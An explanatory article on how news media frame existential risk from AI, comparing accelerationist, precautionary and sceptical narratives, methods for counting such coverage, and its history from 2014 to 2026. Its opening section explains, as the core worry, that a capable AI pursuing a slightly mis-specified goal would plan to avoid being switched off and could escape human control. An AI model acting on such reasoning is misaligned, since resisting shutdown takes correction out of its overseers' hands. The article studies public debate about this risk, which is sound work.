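# How the news media have framed existential risk from AI: accelerationist, precautionary and sceptical narratives

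## What does it mean to frame AI existential risk, and what are the main framings?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In *Existential Risk* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk more broadly as any threat of premature extinction for intelligent life that began on Earth, or of permanent and drastic damage to its potential.

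The worry about AI is mostly about control. Developers are building systems that plan and act with less and less supervision, and they have no dependable way to specify everything that people want from such a system. If a system planned better than its makers and pursued a goal slightly different from the one they intended, any good plan for reaching that goal would include avoiding being switched off, since that would stop the system from reaching it.

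*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar. It requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the loss need not be permanent. A headline about "loss of control" can therefore refer to a temporary failure to control one model or to the end of human self-government.

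People disagree about whether the larger event could happen at all. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found a fragmented literature with many bold and often unsubstantiated claims.

### Frames and agendas

News outlets have covered this dispute since about 2014, and no article has room for all of it, so writers choose what to include and emphasise. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a widely used account of such choices in *Framing* (1993). He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or some mixture of these. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it presented a civil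 war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the offence and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not contain all four parts, and one sentence can contain several.

Framing also depends on what a writer leaves out. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, but 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die.

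Both versions of the disease question contain the same facts, but articles about AI rarely do. A columnist who wants faster AI and one who wants a ban usually cite different facts, forecasts and experts. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) warned against calling such differences framing, because the term would then cover most persuasion. Studies of AI news often use this broader sense anyway. It works well enough for describing coverage, but it makes it hard to tell whether the presentation or the information changed a reader's mind.

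Agenda setting is a separate influence, through which news coverage affects which issues people think are important, whatever their opinions on them. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) tested this using the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and compared the answers with how much emphasis the voters' main newspapers, magazines and television news gave each issue. The correlation was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw conceded that this did not prove the media had set the voters' priorities, because they had compared the voters as a group with the news coverage as a whole and had not followed individuals.

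Ten articles mocking the fear of human extinction from AI may do about as much to put the issue on the public agenda as ten articles endorsing that fear.

### The main framings

Researchers have divided the AI debate in several ways. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used 57 interviews with AI professionals and a computer analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million Twitter posts to identify three main debates. One is about the morality of AI's use, and above all whether to slow down or speed up AI development. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, distinguish three groups: people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists, and critical scholars of AI. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Gilardi, Gohdes and colleagues proposed four narratives (summarised in the Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes*, 2024): existential risk,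 effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks, and a "balanced" narrative whose supporters want to govern existential and immediate risks together.

The table below keeps the division into accelerationist, precautionary and sceptical framings, and subdivides the last two where writers agree on the diagnosis but disagree about what matters or what to do.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
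|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Delay: cures and growth come late, or a rival country gets them first | Regulators and campaigners who slow developers down | Holding back a useful technology harms people | Build fast, with few new rules |
| Precautionary: halting | AI that people cannot control could kill everyone or take the future out of human hands | Companies and states race to build what nobody knows how to control | Nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's life | Pause, stop or ban the most advanced development |
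| Precautionary: pacing | The same danger, with large benefits also at stake | Capabilities grow faster than safety research and law | Developers owe the public care as well as progress | Continue at a deliberately limited speed, with tests and outside checks |
| Sceptical: overblown fear | Alarm without good evidence | Science fiction, weak arguments and hype about what AI can do | Scaremongering is irresponsible | Demand evidence; supporters disagree about regulation |
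| Sceptical: distraction | Harm that AI does now to jobs, bills and rights gets too little attention | Companies and campaigners who point to a speculative future | People who profit from AI escape responsibility for those it already hurts | Make and enforce rules against present harm |

### One sentence, five stories

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement whose signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, also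 signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

The statement contains only about half of Entman's four parts. It has a problem, extinction, and a thin moral judgement, that the problem deserves priority. It gives no cause, and its only remedy is the word "mitigating", which doesn't commit anyone to a pause, a law or a new institution. These gaps probably helped the organisers collect signatures from people who disagree about a great deal, and they left every writer who covered the statement free to supply the missing parts.

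An accelerationist writer would present the statement as the danger, warning that frightened politicians might restrict a technology that could cure diseases. The writer would cite the absence of Meta's leaders from the signatories as evidence that the industry was far from unanimous. The quotations would come from investors and start-up founders.

A writer who favours a halt would open with the fact that the people who build these systems say the systems might kill everyone, and would naturally then ask why they are still building them. As a remedy, the writer could cite an open letter from two months earlier, in which the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

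In a pacing story, the same company heads appear as people who expect great benefits from AI and ask for supervision. A quotation that suits this framing comes from Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, who said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place".

A writer who thinks the fear is overblown would focus on the signatories' failure to give a mechanism, probability or date, and would interview a computer scientist who finds the idea far-fetched. A story that frames the warning as a distraction from present harms might open with a job applicant whom a biased hiring program had turned down, and would point out that several signatories make their living selling AI. The press release is awkward for this framing because it calls it crucial to deal with the harm that AI already causes, and many readers would never learn this if the writer left it out.

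### How a news report carries a frame

Those five stories are invented, and they are blunter than most journalism. Real reports on the statement differ in smaller ways. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) kept the frightening phrase in quotation marks and mentioned the statement's preamble, where the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The technology site Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* described the statement as "effectively confirming those fears", although it confirmed only that well-known people held them. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2023), in the business magazine *Entrepreneur*, called the sentence "ominous" and followed it with "Yikes."

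Some of the alarm in the coverage came from the organisers. The signatories had asked for AI risk to be treated as a priority in the way nuclear war is, but the press release's headline put the risk itself on the scale of nuclear war, and Engadget's headline did the same.

An opinion piece argues openly, so readers can dispute its frame. Grady and Castro (2023), for example, state their remedy in the title, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. A news reporter can convey an equally definite frame without arguing for it, through keywords, stock phrases and, above all, the choice of whom to quote. Researchers call the privilege of being quoted *standing*. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) explains that actors with standing speak for themselves in the news, while others are only discussed.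 A report that quotes four signatories and closes with one doubtful professor includes both sides, but still leaves most readers with the signatories' definition of the problem.

Entman argued that reporters can follow the rules of objectivity and still convey one dominant frame, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story is different from giving a rival interpretation equal prominence. His example was the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when news reports offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait did not count as news by ordinary standards because political elites were not arguing for it. Scheufele and Tewksbury stress that most journalists are not trying to spin a story, but need frames to fit a complicated issue into the space they have.

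### Why the categories overlap

Real articles do not fit neatly into one framing. Accelerationists and sceptics are the easiest to confuse, because both can call the fear of extinction overblown and then ask for opposite policies. Grady and Castro, writing for a think tank, described worry about generative AI as a "tech panic" and advised policymakers to hold off on new laws aimed at the technology until the hysteria faded. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making, object to debates about superintelligence, though they take long-term risks seriously. They want more accountability for AI.

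The two camps often disagree about the technology as well. Many critics of extinction talk think that companies exaggerate what AI can do, whereas accelerationists generally expect future AI to be extremely capable, according to an interviewee of the trade publication TechTarget. On this question accelerationists are closer to the people they call "doomers", a usually hostile label for those who think AI is likely to cause human extinction. Zai and colleagues treat AI as panacea and AI as destroyer as the positive and negative ends of a single frame, "boon and bane". Another TechTarget interviewee attributed to accelerationists the view that even human extinction would be acceptable, because intelligence itself would go on advancing. Bostrom's wording refers to intelligent life from Earth and does not mention humans, so it is not obvious that this outcome would count as an existential catastrophe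 under his definition.

The pacing framing overlaps with both accelerationism and calls for a halt because its supporters accept both the promise and the danger of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" without recommending a policy. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Accelerationists can cite the risk of acting early, and campaigners for a halt can cite the risk of waiting.

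Supporters of precaution and of the distraction argument clashed in March 2023, when researchers on AI's social harms attacked the pause letter for favouring speculative risks over damage that the industry was already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the two sides agree on a good deal. Both worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policy proposals. They disagree most sharply about how likely AI is to escape control. The distraction argument is also a claim about agenda setting, that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) dispute this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

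Because the framings overlap so much, the proposed remedy is usually the best clue to which one an article uses. A lobbyist against regulation and a civil-rights lawyer might both say that the fear is exaggerated, but they would usually differ on what to do about AI. Many news reports don't discuss remedies, so a researcher has to go by the choice of words and sources, and two careful coders may well classify the same article differently.

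## How much AI news is about existential risk, and how do researchers measure it?

Existential risk is a small part of AI news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos examined English-language news sites in 27 countries and found existential risk in 7.24% of the articles that described any negative impact of AI, which is about 2.8% of all the AI articles in their sample. Both figures depend on a long series of filters, most of which removed some kinds of article more than others.

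### How 1.2 million articles became 42,853

Allaham and colleagues first searched GDELT, a public database that tracks online news worldwide, for 41 keywords, including "artificial intelligence", "ChatGPT" and "facial recognition". They collected the URLs of 1,218,058 English-language articles that 21,383 outlets in 30 countries had published between January 2022 and October 2024. To exclude corporate and technical blogs, they kept only articles from sites on a list of national news outlets from Media Cloud, an open-source news archive, which left 235,636 articles.

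They also wanted to compare outlets by political leaning, so they kept only the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, had placed on the left-right spectrum. This left 163,314 articles from 277 sites. Software could download the full text of only 42,853 of them, about 26%. Most of the rest were behind paywalls or sign-up walls, or were no longer online.

Paywalls skew the sample because subscription newspapers lose more articles than free sites do, and a few titles can end up dominating what is left. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study, *The Guardian*, which is free to read, supplied 38% of the British articles on AI's negative impacts, while *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* together supplied about a quarter of the American ones. The 7.24% figure is too low if subscription newspapers write about extinction more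 often than free sites do, and too high if they write about it less often, but researchers can't tell which from the articles they were able to download.

Restricting the sample to English has a clearer effect. The 253 articles from Germany and 217 from France come from outlets that publish in English, which are a poor guide to what most people in those countries read. The sample includes nothing from Latin America, and 43% of its articles are from the United States.

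The study's data end in October 2024, and it gives a single average for 34 months, which include almost a year before the release of ChatGPT as well as the extinction statement of May 2023. That average can't be taken as the current share. In September 2026, nearly two years after the data end, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon published a resignation post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. It drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

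### Sorting the risks

Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify articles that described any effect of AI, good or bad. It flagged 32,439 articles. They then used it to summarise each negative impact in those articles in one sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

Two of the authors sorted 1,060 of these sentences by hand. They started from a list of AI risks that other researchers had drawn from government and company policies. The list had no category for existential risk, so they added one, defined as the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation. They also added 15 other categories. GPT-4o then sorted the remaining sentences. The authors merged the categories into 12 broad ones and analysed the six that the model had classified well enough.

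| Risk category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles | Number of impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election interference | 50.6% | 14,824 |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% | 9,169 |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% | 3,345 |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech, help with building weapons | 8.29% | 2,353 |
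| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.24% | 1,647 |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.86% | 560 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several risks. Societal risks had the largest share in every region, though the share for existential risk varied with region and political leaning.

Existential risk ranks ninth of the study's twelve categories by number of impacts. The abstract lists it fifth because it includes only the six categories that passed the accuracy check. Four of the omitted categories are larger: system and operational risks, problems of AI governance, false or low-quality information, and usability. Even so, existential risk, an abstract threat that has not happened, got about four times as many articles as AI's environmental damage, which the authors found perplexing given how politicised climate change is.

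Existential risk's share of coverage depends heavily on the denominator. It accounts for 3.5% of all the negative impacts, 7.24% of the articles with a negative impact, and 2.8% of all 42,853 downloaded articles (roughly 1,180). Writers can therefore use the same data to argue that the media are obsessed with doom or that they ignore it. The 2.8% probably slightly underestimates how much AI news is about existential risk, because the 41 keywords included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which will have brought in some articles that have little to do with AI.

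Other research suggests the share is small. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors' review of 30 studies, which found that most research describes AI coverage as largely positive and framed around the economy. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent American dailies, found more emphasis on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures.

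### What an F1 score of 0.82 means

Allaham and colleagues report an F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, of 0.82. The score applies only to the first step, which is deciding whether an article describes any effect of AI. One author answered that yes-or-no question by hand for 300 articles and said yes to 231 (77%). GPT-4o then answered it for the same articles. The study doesn't include the raw counts, but the invented counts below would produce its scores.

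| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Author says yes (231 articles) | 209 | 22 |
| Author says no (69 articles) | 17 | 52 |

In this example the model says yes 226 times and is right 209 times, so its *precision* is 92%. It finds 209 of the 231 articles it should find, so its *recall* is 90%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 0.91 for the yes answers. The formula pulls the result towards the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't score well by labelling every article yes. The no answers have a precision of 70% and a recall of 75%, which gives 0.73, and the average of the two scores is 0.82. The model gets 39 of the 300 articles wrong.

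Only the sorting of the one-sentence summaries shows how well the model recognises talk of extinction. The average F1 score for that step was much lower, at 0.60, but existential risk scored 0.84. The two authors had put 38 of their 1,060 sentences in that category. GPT-4o found about 36 of them and wrongly added about 12 others. If it made errors at the same rates across the whole collection, the true number of existential impacts would be nearer 1,300 than 1,647, or 2.7% of all impacts instead of 3.5%. That correction is rough, because it depends on 38 examples.

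Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. The authors judged that 97 of the 1,060 sentences described no negative impact, but GPT-4o correctly classified only about five of these and put nearly all the rest in a risk category, which inflates the totals. The study also gives no accuracy score for the summarising step, so nobody would know if GPT-4o left a paragraph about extinction out of its summary.

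The instructions to GPT-4o printed in the appendix also mistakenly define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the definition of ethical risks. If the model did receive that text, it must have classified articles by the category's name instead of the definition. Its high recall suggests that the mistake did little harm, but anyone who reuses the instructions should correct it first.

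### Hand coding

The traditional alternative, having people read the articles and fill in a coding sheet, is slow. Zai and colleagues needed eleven trained coders and three rounds of test coding to analyse 2,594 Swiss, German, British and American newspaper articles from November 2020 to November 2022. Of these, 1,588 contained a frame.

People also disagree, so researchers have several coders classify the same material and calculate a coefficient of agreement, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Zai and colleagues got 0.70 for frames, which they considered satisfactory. With about ten frames to choose from, that means two coders picked the same one roughly 73% of the time. The two authors who sorted sentences for the 27-country study reached 0.97 on a similar coefficient, but their task was much easier because GPT-4o had already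 reduced each article to single sentences, and the hard part is deciding what an article is mainly about.

The coders, working by hand, found an "apocalyptic" position, in which AI escapes control, takes power or brings about humanity's downfall, in 277 of 6,841 frames, about 4%. That is close to the 3.5% of impacts in the 27-country study, but the similarity may be a coincidence. The sample ended two weeks before ChatGPT came out and includes hopeful frames as well as worried ones, and the apocalyptic category also covers AI simply being superior to people.

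### Keyword lists

Counting words takes less work, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for any that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 forms of words such as "risk", "fear" and "crisis". It found 7,787, and their share of the newspaper rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

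Shen's 7.70% and the 7.24% from the 27-country study measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the studies agree. Shen's figure is the share of all *Journal* articles that mention both AI and some kind of risk, and most of those risks are far less severe than human extinction.

Some of the risks in these articles don't come from AI, because an article can mention an AI product in one paragraph and a banking crisis in another. Shen used software to group the articles into 18 topics and checked the 20 most typical articles in each. In four of the topics, at most three of the 20 articles discussed harm from AI.

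Short search terms can also match irrelevant text. "LLM" can mean a large language model or a Master of Laws degree, so Shen left it out. Zai and colleagues didn't search for "AI" or its German equivalent "KI" because the letters matched other text, such as authors' initials, and they accepted that they would miss articles that never spell the term out. A keyword list for existential risk can also miss articles that describe the end of humanity without using "extinction" or "existential".

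### Topic models

A topic model finds words that tend to appear in the same articles and groups them into topics, without needing a list of words in advance. It represents each article as a mixture of these topics. A researcher then looks at the words in each topic and decides what it is about. The most common type treats an article as a bag of words and ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "AI will destroy humanity" from "humanity will destroy AI".

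This process can miss rare subjects. Shen matched the topics from the *Journal* to seven broad types of AI risk, and the type that covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems received a weight of zero, even though the collection contained an article headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". This hardly matters for Shen's purpose, which was to explain share prices, but the zero does not mean that the newspaper never covered the subject.

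Anthis and colleagues used a newer type of topic model that accounts for which words have similar meanings. They say it can produce 100 or 200 coherent topics, whereas older models start to break down at ten or twenty. In newspapers, the model found a topic that they labelled "X-risk Campaigns". The five terms closest to it included "doomsday", but also "autonomous weapons" and "originally appeared", which looks like newspaper boilerplate. A count based on this topic would mix coverage of human extinction with coverage of autonomous weapons, a separate cause with its own campaigners.

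Zai and colleagues ran the most direct test of a topic model by applying one to the articles that their coders had read. The two methods gave fairly similar results on subject matter. Progress was the most common frame in both, at 35.5% by hand and 29.6% with the topic model. But the coders found mostly favourable views of AI's practical and economic effects, while the model classified most of them as unfavourable, because it used combinations of words to classify tone without accounting for context. A hopeful report on software that detects tumours, for instance, contains many grim words.

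The software they used to identify speakers was also inaccurate. It attributed 32.8% of the voices in the debate to politicians, compared with 3.2% in the hand coding, partly because it couldn't distinguish politicians who were speaking from those an article only mentioned.

Language models like GPT-4o should avoid many of these errors because they process whole sentences in context. Zai and colleagues expect them to help, but warn that they make it harder to see how the data were processed. For a rare subject like existential risk, the most convincing approach would probably be to classify articles with a language model and check the results against several hundred hand-coded articles on that subject, many more than the 38 sentences available so far.

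### Mentioning, reporting and mocking

Even a perfect count of mentions would not show what the writer thinks of the risk. The *Entrepreneur* article that responded to the 2023 extinction statement with "Yikes" took the danger seriously. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from a Washington think tank, lists AI's "existential threat to humanity" with imaginary catastrophes such as peak oil and the zombie apocalypse. It says of the people who warn about the threat, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". A search for "extinction" or "existential threat" would count both as articles about existential risk.

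Axios is harder to classify. In its article on the September 2026 panic, it reports other people's estimates, including Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, without arguing that they are correct. But it also asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether the article is neutral reporting or a warning.

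The 27-country study doesn't separate these cases. Allaham and colleagues told GPT-4o to list the risks and harms that AI has caused or might cause, but didn't ask it whether the writer believed in them. An article that mentions extinction only to mock the idea could therefore count towards the 7.24%. The share of articles that endorse the fear must be smaller, though the study doesn't show by how much. This matters little for research on agenda setting, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the figure as evidence that the media promote or dismiss the fear.

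Hand coding can capture attitudes if the coding scheme has categories for them. The scheme Zai and colleagues used has a category for apocalyptic views of AI but none for articles that dismiss those views as nonsense. Their coders would probably have put such articles under scientific and technical uncertainty, together with complaints that the technology doesn't work well enough yet.

### Counts for 2025 and 2026

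No count of existential-risk coverage from Media Cloud, GDELT or television transcripts turned up for 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest alternative is a commercial study by Sanchis (2026) for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for its clients. *Perceptions of AI* analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, drawn from 500 outlets in 45 markets. CARMA's earlier report, *Hype, hope or harm?*, covered 12,000 articles from 2025.

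Sanchis charts 16 narratives about AI month by month from January 2025, including "AI as an existential threat", but gives no figure for that one. It was not among the four leading narratives of early 2026, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race. Among the risks, AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight ranked first in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. Loss of oversight is a much broader category than extinction, so its ranking is weak evidence of how often journalists wrote about extinction.

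Databases of AI incidents can't replace studies of how much AI news is about existential risk. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts press reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. Such a database could include human extinction only as a hazard, because nobody would survive to report it as an incident.

All of these figures end before September 2026, when Axios wrote that extinction had entered the mainstream conversation. An updated count of articles would show whether news outlets then covered it more, but it would still count a story that millions of people read the same as one that hardly anyone opened.

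## How did the coverage change between 2014 and 2026?

Warnings that AI might end humanity became a recurring news story in 2014, returned much more prominently in 2023 and drew their largest audience so far in September 2026. Coverage in the years between is harder to describe, because most researchers have counted all AI news together and treated extinction as one risk among many.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

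In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a long, technical book about how a machine far more intelligent than people might take control of the future. It reached a wider public partly through the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

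The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the software that helped him to speak, which used a simple form of AI. A month later Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. In the letter, which was much milder than either man's remarks, they asked for research into how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls.

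Neither Hawking nor Musk did AI research, so a sceptical writer could dismiss them as famous outsiders. That was harder in 2023, when the people giving warnings included Hinton and Bengio, whose research had made the new systems possible.

### What researchers found in the 2010s

The content analyses of that decade are out of date because they describe AI news before chatbots, when a typical article might be about a company's new product or a computer that played Go.

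*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined coverage in five American newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018, using coders to read a sample of 399 articles that mentioned AI. Business was the main topic of 35% of the articles, and "threat" was the main topic of about 8.5% (34 articles). Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit (52.9%) than a risk (47.6%).

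The coders also rated how specifically each article described the risks it mentioned. The articles described job losses, privacy and misuse fairly concretely, and more concretely than any of the benefits, but they described the threat to human existence vaguely. Critics also called the warnings of 2026 vague. Some of the vagueness is inherent in the subject, since a reporter can interview someone who lost a job to a machine but has no past case of extinction by AI to investigate.

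The sample can't show what effect Hawking and Musk had. The percentages for each year imply that it contained only 10 articles from 2014 and 24 from 2015. About two thirds of the articles that the researchers drew on came from *The New York Times*. They give the total as 2,485, but the figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 equals the number from the *Los Angeles Times*, so someone probably counted that newspaper twice.

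*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) examines 3,098 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary. The number of articles almost quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then fell. Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and the coverage became more critical in tone.

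That growing criticism is not evidence of growing fear of extinction, because Nguyen and Hekman searched only for words connected with four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and false information. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of them. An article about human extinction would have counted as mentioning a risk only if it also touched on one of those four.

### ChatGPT and the language of warning

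*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

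Their method, frame semantics, comes from linguistics, and its frames are much smaller than Entman's. A semantic frame is a type of situation with a set of roles. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a frame called *Warning*, which has roles for the speaker, the message and the topic. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the artists are the speaker and the use of such images is the topic. Software labelled 420,155 frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

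The researchers then compared how often each frame occurred before and after the release. The second period had 7.6 times as many frames in total, so a frame's share rose only if its count grew by more than that factor. The last column below shows how each frame's share changed, with 1.0 meaning no change.

| Frame | Uses before ChatGPT | Uses after | Share after ÷ share before |
|---|---|---|---|
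| Warning | 37 | 845 | 3.0 |
| Risky situation (a danger, often with no victim named) | 116 | 1,644 | 1.9 |
| Being at risk (somebody or something is in danger) | 110 | 1,156 | 1.4 |
| Killing | 45 | 430 | 1.3 |
| Destroying | 25 | 212 | 1.1 |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | 0.9 |
| Predicament (mostly the word "problem") | 98 | 452 | 0.6 |

The share of warnings tripled, while the changes for killing, destroying and catastrophe were small enough to be due to chance. So many more people warned about AI in the news, but catastrophe did not take up a clearly larger part of the coverage. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can) also stayed at about 1.9%. The number of these articles rose from 15 to 100, however, so a daily news reader would have come across the idea far more often.

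Two people read 200 sentences from each period that contained a danger-related frame to find out what the danger was. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other got 31% and 67.5%. Most of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. Very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one reader and from 16% to 30.5% for the other. Writers often didn't say whether a phrase like "the dangers of AI" referred to extinction or to cheating on homework.

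Ryazanov and colleagues write that the main trends are almost certainly due to the release of ChatGPT. This explanation is convincing for the number of articles but less so for the warnings. Their data run to 31 May 2023, so the second period includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the first two days after the extinction statement was published. Reports on those events would have raised the count of warnings even if ChatGPT had changed nothing else.

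The mix of outlets changed too. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, and the Indian sites had published very little about AI before the release. Some of the apparent change in tone may therefore come from differences between outlets that had long covered AI and those that had just started. The researchers also found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth.

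### The peak of 2023

The Future of Life Institute dated its pause letter 22 March 2023. Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and more than 30,000 people eventually added their names. The letter said governments should impose a pause if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, but no leading laboratory announced one.

The letter asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, and whether they should automate fulfilling jobs, develop minds that might replace humans and risk losing control of civilisation. A reporter could therefore write about the letter at length without mentioning extinction, or write only about extinction.

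In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and told *The New York Times* that he had revised his estimate of how soon general AI would arrive. The extinction statement followed on 30 May. *TIME* then ran "The End of Humanity" on the cover of its 12 June issue, with a question about how real the risk was.

Nobody has shown that extinction took up a larger share of AI news in 2023 than in 2024 or 2025, though these events make 2023 seem the obvious high point. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues gives no figures for single years.

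### 2024 to the summer of 2026

The lack of yearly figures also makes it risky to call 2024 a lull. In May, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the safety researcher Jan Leike both left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that drew 6.1 million views, according to the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Later that year, Californian politicians argued over a bill on catastrophic AI risks, which the governor vetoed in September, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in October.

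Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw the departures from OpenAI as an internal quarrel because they came only months after its board dismissed and reinstated Altman. That may be right, but it is an impression that isn't based on a count of articles.

For 2025 there is better evidence about AI news in general. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* used Media Cloud to search more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that AI coverage surged that year, then hovered around 10% of their output until June 2026. If 2.8% of those articles were about existential risk, as in the 27-country study, that would be about one news story in 360. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples and assumes that the share had not changed since 2024.

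Existential risk had prominent moments in 2025. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. In October the Future of Life Institute released another open letter, asking for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost everything, until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The CARMA study ranked AI beyond human oversight first among the risks in that year's coverage, which is consistent with renewed attention to existential risk but doesn't prove it.

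The press could still treat such warnings lightly in 2026. That February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying "the world is in peril". The letter reached about a million views in 48 hours. PC Gamer called it one of "the wackiest letters you'll ever read" and was amused by its four footnotes and closing poem.

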